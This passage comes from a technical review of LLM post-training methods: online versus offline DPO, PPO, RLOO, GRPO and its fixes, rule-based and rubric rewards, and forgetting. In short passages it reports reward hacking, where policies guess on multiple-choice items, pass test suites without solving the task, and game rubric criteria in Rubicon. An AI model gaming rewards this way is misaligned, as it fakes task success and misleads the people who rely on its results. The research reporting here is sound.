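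At any given KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness. Both kinds of training eventually showed over-optimization. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which favored offline training in that respect. They used IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error, so the study is indirect evidence about DPO.

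They then tested possible explanations for the gap. To give the offline policy the same coverage, they shuffled all the data from an online run and used it for offline training, but this helped little on most datasets. Using policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap without closing it. Having the SFT model write at least one of the two responses in each pair helped most consistently, because it brings the data close to what the policy would write at the start of training.

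Six weeks after the DPO explainer, Wolfe published *Online versus Offline RL for LLMs*. The subtitle describes it as a deep dive into "the online-offline performance gap in LLM alignment", whereas Wolfe had earlier written that a gap "can exist".

A more recent paper, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested DPO itself and varied how often the training data changed. The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline condition, this model wrote all the responses before training began. In the online condition, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. In the semi-online condition, the researchers updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses only every few steps. They ran separate experiments on math problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward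 model scored the responses. They also ran GRPO online for comparison.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Math500 is a set of math problems. AlpacaEval uses a language model, here a version of GPT-4, to judge responses to general instructions, with a correction for length. Offline DPO improved on the starting model in both, but online DPO gained almost twice as much in math and more than twice as much on instructions. Offline DPO gained less because its preference pairs went out of date as the model changed. Data from other models cannot explain the difference, since the offline pairs came from the starting model.

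The results for semi-online DPO suggest that generated responses go out of date slowly. In math, updating the model that generates them only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. For instruction following, the researchers found that interval too unstable. Infrequent updates are useful in practice because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

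The study also tests DPO's loss without its usual offline dataset. When trained on newly generated responses, DPO did about as well as GRPO, so its weakness seems to come more from offline data than from the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues also report that the chosen responses did not become much less likely in their online and semi-online math runs. But online DPO loses part of the method's appeal, because the developer needs a reward model or a checker to judge each new response, as well as a system to generate text during training.

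Online DPO on user requests alone also made the model worse at math, lowering its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both user requests and math problems raised accuracy to 57.3% and still improved the instruction-following results. The researchers tested only one starting model, so the figures may differ for others.

### Why new responses help

New responses help even when no person judges them, which is odd because the reward model learned from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so its labels cannot add information about people's preferences. Swamy and colleagues formalize this argument by proving that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the best policy is among those available.

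They then tested the prediction on the Reddit summarization task, using small Pythia models. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst as a new pair. Online training still clearly won when GPT-4o judged the results, even with the same settings and number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the search easier.

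Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model needs to learn only the easier skill, which it can do well with limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by some simple standard. DPO has to learn the harder skill directly from the comparisons and searches a much larger space.

Some of the evidence fits this well. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging is the simpler task. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same model and data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, separate preference models likewise reached 70% to 90% accuracy on the training comparisons, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. So Wolfe is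 right that DPO trains a reward model, but it tends to be a weaker one. The gap between offline and online training also disappeared when Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge.

Swamy and colleagues present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and tested it in detail on one task with small models. Tang and colleagues give more weight to the sampling itself as an explanation for the gap. They also found that a policy's accuracy at ranking responses did not predict how good its own responses were, so a better implicit reward alone might not close the gap.

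*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analyzes when RLHF or DPO should perform better. Its first results assume unlimited data and exact optimization. If the reward model can represent people's true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy, RLHF and DPO do equally well. If only the policy model can't, RLHF does at least as well as DPO because it can still find the best policy available, and online DPO does not necessarily match it. If only the reward model can't, DPO has the advantage because RLHF would train the policy on a distorted score. If neither can, either method may do better. But if the two models have identical limits, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

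RLHF also has an advantage over DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the reward could depend on d features but depends on only k of them. The reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, the error is about 345/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO. The reason resembles the one Swamy and colleagues give. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must also learn, at each token, how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. That depends on the reference model's behavior as well as the reward, so it isn't simple even when the reward depends on only a few features.

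Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. RLHF beat DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer. The models are old and small, but the results show that the choice between RLHF and DPO depends on the quality of the reward model, and a team with a poor one may do better with DPO.

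### DPO alongside online training

Wolfe concludes that developers still use DPO heavily, often "in tandem with online algorithms". The studies above mostly treat the two as alternatives, so their results aren't evidence against using one after the other. In support of that sequence, Swamy and colleagues found that running online DPO on a policy already trained with offline DPO improved it further without any new human data.

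Two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, follow this pattern, running SFT first, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe cites the Tülu 3 report in the DPO explainer and wrote about Olmo 3 in December 2025. DPO adjusts the model with little compute, using a fixed set of comparisons, and can target qualities such as style that no program can check.

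## From PPO to simpler algorithms and other sources of reward

Online training needs an algorithm that turns scores into changes to the policy. Early RLHF used PPO, and Wolfe's account of it has changed. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, part of the series begun in September 2023, calls it "incredibly easy to understand and use". The September 2025 explainer on REINFORCE describes PPO as complex and resource-intensive, with four copies of the language model in memory, many settings to tune and training that can become unstable. Two months later, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* says that people outside the top laboratories understand PPO poorly "for good reason".

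PPO had not changed, but Wolfe was comparing it with different methods. The first explainer compares it with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that solves a constrained optimization problem at every update. PPO looks simple by comparison because it needs only a loss function and ordinary gradient descent. The 2025 explainers compare it with SFT, DPO and REINFORCE, which need fewer models and less tuning. Both comparisons are fair, but the first was a poor guide to the work of training a language model. Its test results came from continuous control problems and Atari games, which don't require fitting several large language models into memory. The first explainer now opens with a note directing readers to a newer version.

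### How PPO limits an update

PPO belongs to a family of methods that follow the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to earn more reward:

gradient = E[ Σ A_t · ∇ log π( token t | text so far ) ]

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the two factors. The first, A_t, measures how good the outcome was. The second is the change in parameters that makes a token more likely. A positive A_t makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

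The simplest choice for A_t is the reward itself, but that makes the updates noisy. If every response scores between 7 and 9, training pushes up the probability of each one, and the better responses gain only because they are pushed harder. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. With a baseline of 8, a response that scores 7 gets −1 and becomes less likely. A_t then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected.

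Generating responses is slow, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO tracks the change with a ratio r, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximizes

min( r·A, clip( r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε )·A )

Suppose ε is 0.2 and training has already made a token 1.5 times as likely. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller, 1.2. Raising the ratio further would not change this value, so the objective no longer pushes the token's probability up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.5. This value still depends on the ratio, so the objective still pushes the token's probability down.

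Wolfe describes clipping imprecisely when he says that PPO imposes a penalty "if the KL divergence is too large", because the clipped objective contains no KL term. When the advantage is positive, the objective is flat once the ratio exceeds 1.2, whereas a penalty would pull the ratio back. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates driven by other tokens can still push a token's ratio well past 1.2. The ratio is also computed only for tokens the policy wrote, while the KL divergence depends on everything it could have written.

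Wolfe is more accurate in the GRPO explainer, where he says clipping "disincentivizes large policy ratios". But the same passage says clipping "forces" the ratio into its range, which is true only of the clipped copy in the formula. In RLHF, developers usually add a separate KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model, while clipping compares it with the policy as it was before the latest updates.

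### One score for a whole response

To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a value function, or critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response. Wolfe explains that developers credit that score to the last token, and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. The critic therefore has to learn these predictions mostly from one number at the end. Wolfe doubts that it can learn to predict accurately this way and argues that judging the response as a whole should be enough.

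A critic can learn from a single final score, as chess programs do when they learn to evaluate positions from the results of whole games. Memory use is a stronger argument against the critic. Wolfe estimates that training a model takes about 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, and running one takes about 2 GB. With 7-billion-parameter models, PPO would need roughly 224 GB to train the policy and critic and 28 GB to run the reference and reward models. Removing the critic cuts the total from 252 GB to 140 GB, before counting the memory that long responses take up. The saving is smaller if the critic is only an extra layer on the policy, an option Wolfe mentions in both the old and the new explainers.

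REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, doesn't use a critic. It treats the whole response as one action and uses an average of recent rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has the policy generate several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO also compares rewards within a group, but it subtracts the whole group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

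Suppose the policy writes four responses to a math problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. For a correct response, the other three rewards average 0.33, so its advantage in RLOO is 0.67. For an incorrect one, the other three average 0.67, so its advantage is −0.67. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table adds two other groups and a version of GRPO without the division.

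| Rewards | RLOO (correct / incorrect) | GRPO (correct / incorrect) | GRPO without the division (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 / −0.67 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / −0.33 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wolfe's sample code would give ±0.87 for the first group instead of ±1, because PyTorch's default formula for the standard deviation divides by three rather than four.

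The main evidence that RLHF doesn't need PPO comes from *Back to Basics* (2024), by Arash Ahmadian and colleagues. They argued that PPO's designers wanted to stabilize networks learning from scratch, whereas RLHF starts with a capable model. Wolfe reports that they trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. PPO did best with the setting that relies least on the critic's intermediate predictions, even though its updates are the noisiest. REINFORCE and RLOO both beat PPO. With four responses per prompt, RLOO's simulated win rate was 10.4 percentage points higher than PPO's on summaries and 14.5 higher on dialogue. With Llama the difference was 32.1 points.

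Those margins may partly reflect how well the researchers tuned PPO. In a later Hugging Face test that Wolfe also covers, RLOO was competitive with PPO on summaries, used 50–70% less memory and ran two to three times as fast. The evidence that RLOO saves memory and time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better models.

### Repairing GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, and made it popular in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Wolfe calls the algorithm "refreshingly simple" in the November 2025 explainer, but warns six weeks later in *GRPO++* that this simplicity can be deceptive. *DAPO*, a paper that introduces a variant of GRPO, reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model.

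DAPO argues that clipping makes the responses in a group more and more alike. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Training therefore favors tokens that are already likely. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.

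When every response in a group is correct, as in the last row of the table, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so DAPO drops such prompts and samples others. It also gives every token in the batch equal weight, whereas GRPO weighted every response equally, so each token in a long response counted for less. Finally, DAPO penalizes overlong responses gradually, because cutting off a sound argument and marking it wrong can give the model a misleading signal. With all four changes, the score reached 50% in half the training steps that DeepSeek had used.

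Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes two divisions from GRPO's formula because each introduces a bias. The first divides each response's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. The policy can therefore learn to ramble when it is wrong, and some of the growth in response length that people had taken for deeper reasoning comes from the formula. The second divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one response in 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group.

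Without the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant, which is 0.75 for groups of four, as the table shows. The main remaining difference is the clipped ratio, which has no effect if the developer makes only one update per batch, as DeepSeekMath did. Removing the standard deviation, one of the fixes Wolfe presents as refinements of GRPO, therefore brings it close to the older RLOO algorithm.

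Other faults come from the software. Developers usually generate responses with one program and update the model with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. This makes training that looks online slightly off-policy. Truncated importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. Olmo 3 combines this correction with the fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and drops the KL penalty.

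It isn't clear how many of these repairs a developer needs. *Tricks or Traps* (Liu et al., 2026) found that a plain PPO loss with two added techniques and no critic consistently beat both GRPO and DAPO. Wolfe lists this result near the end, alongside a method that brings the critic back, but doesn't try to reconcile the two. Most of the experiments use math problems, and Wolfe notes that researchers often assume the findings will carry over to other subjects.

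The choice of base model can also make results misleading. Dr. GRPO's developers found that Qwen-2.5 models did about 60% better on math without the usual prompt template. A poor template can therefore lower the starting score and exaggerate the gain from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards from rules

GRPO became popular while the sources of reward were also changing, and people often confuse the two developments. Wolfe points out that GRPO does not by itself make the reward model unnecessary. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a reward model, and a developer can also use PPO with a rule-based reward.

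Wolfe argues that developers can train for longer with rule-based rewards because these are harder to game than a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, with one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. It approached the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, and its responses grew longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives.

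In the GRPO explainer, Wolfe says that this behavior "naturally emerges" from training. *GRPO++* repeats the idea in its background section but later reports evidence that the behavior doesn't come entirely from training. Dr. GRPO's developers found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already reflected on its answers in many cases. Training made reflection more frequent, but the responses that contained it were no more accurate.

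Rules work only where a program can check the result, and models trained on them may do worse at tasks such as creative writing. R1-Zero mixed languages and wrote answers that were hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and, in the last stage, reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Even in math, a character-by-character comparison with the known solution can reject a correct answer written in a different form. Some developers therefore ask a language model whether the two match, which means the "verifiable" reward again depends on a model that can make mistakes.

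A rule can also reward the wrong thing, because a policy can pass a deterministic check without doing the task. Wolfe warns that a policy can earn rewards on multiple-choice questions by guessing, and says that developers commonly remove such questions. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Similarly, a program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on cases the suite leaves out.

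### Rewards from written rubrics

Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes using rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade a response. Developers can read and edit it, like the principles in Constitutional AI. Wolfe calls rubrics "a practical middle ground" between fixed rules and preference labels.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. By Wolfe's account, a language model used an expert reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and a response fails only the important criterion, its reward is (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65. Asking the judge for a single score based on the whole rubric worked slightly better.

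They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts in each field. Rubrics clearly beat a judge that scored responses out of ten without one. In the main experiments, they were only marginally better than a judge that was given the reference answer, though the gain was larger in a later experiment on medical conversations. Generic rubrics and rubrics written without a reference answer did poorly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the expert's answer, which someone still has to supply.

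OpenRubrics, also covered in the explainer, used rubrics to help a reward model choose between two responses. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 61.7% for the best competing model of similar size. The gains were largest on instruction-following, where the criteria are explicit. Wolfe acknowledges that rubrics helped less with subjective criteria, which is a weakness in a method meant to extend reinforcement learning to subjective tasks.

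Wolfe says that detailed rubrics reduce the risk of reward hacking, but that it is still one of the biggest risks of training on them. Rubicon, a 2025 project that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics, shows how these can both be true. After the first phase of training, its developers examined responses with abnormally high rewards and found recurring ways the policy had gamed the criteria. Once they added a rubric to penalize these patterns, training stayed stable for many more steps.

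The repair worked on exploits that the developers had already noticed. An exploit that raised scores only a little would not have stood out in a search for abnormal rewards. Throughout the training of DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, a language model updates the rubrics and can add criteria against bad habits as they appear. This catches problems sooner, but the language model still has to detect them.

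Rubicon's developers also found that criteria can conflict. Training only on instruction-following made the model less creative, and training only on creativity and empathy made it follow instructions less strictly. They reduced the conflict by training in stages. The final model gained 5.2 percentage points on open-ended benchmarks after training on about 5,000 examples, without losing general ability.

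### What the model forgets

Training on a new task often damages older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe argues that reinforcement learning resists it far better than SFT does. In one study Wolfe covers, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven datasets in turn. After SFT, the model's average accuracy across the seven tasks was 54.0%, and its accuracy on each task had fallen by an average of 10.4 points from its best. After GRPO, average accuracy was 60.0% and the average fall was 2.3 points. Training on all the datasets at once gave an average accuracy of 62.9%.

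Removing the KL penalty did not increase forgetting, even though the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Training did become less stable, and the researchers had to restart it repeatedly.

A second study suggests that the data explains the difference instead. SFT on responses the policy had written during reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. Another group found that models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, they built an SFT dataset that minimized this movement, and SFT on it beat reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes less from reinforcement learning itself than from training on text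 the model was already likely to produce.

Wolfe notes that in the second study, SFT on a stronger model's responses caused more forgetting but also led to better performance on the target task. A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting in SFT, so the size of the gap depends on the settings. Wolfe also calls these experiments simple proxies for the continual learning that a deployed model would need.

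All of the main comparisons use GRPO with verifiable rewards, so they provide little evidence about training on a learned reward model, where results have been worse. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a policy with online DPO on user requests alone, and it became worse at math even though it, too, was learning from its own new responses.
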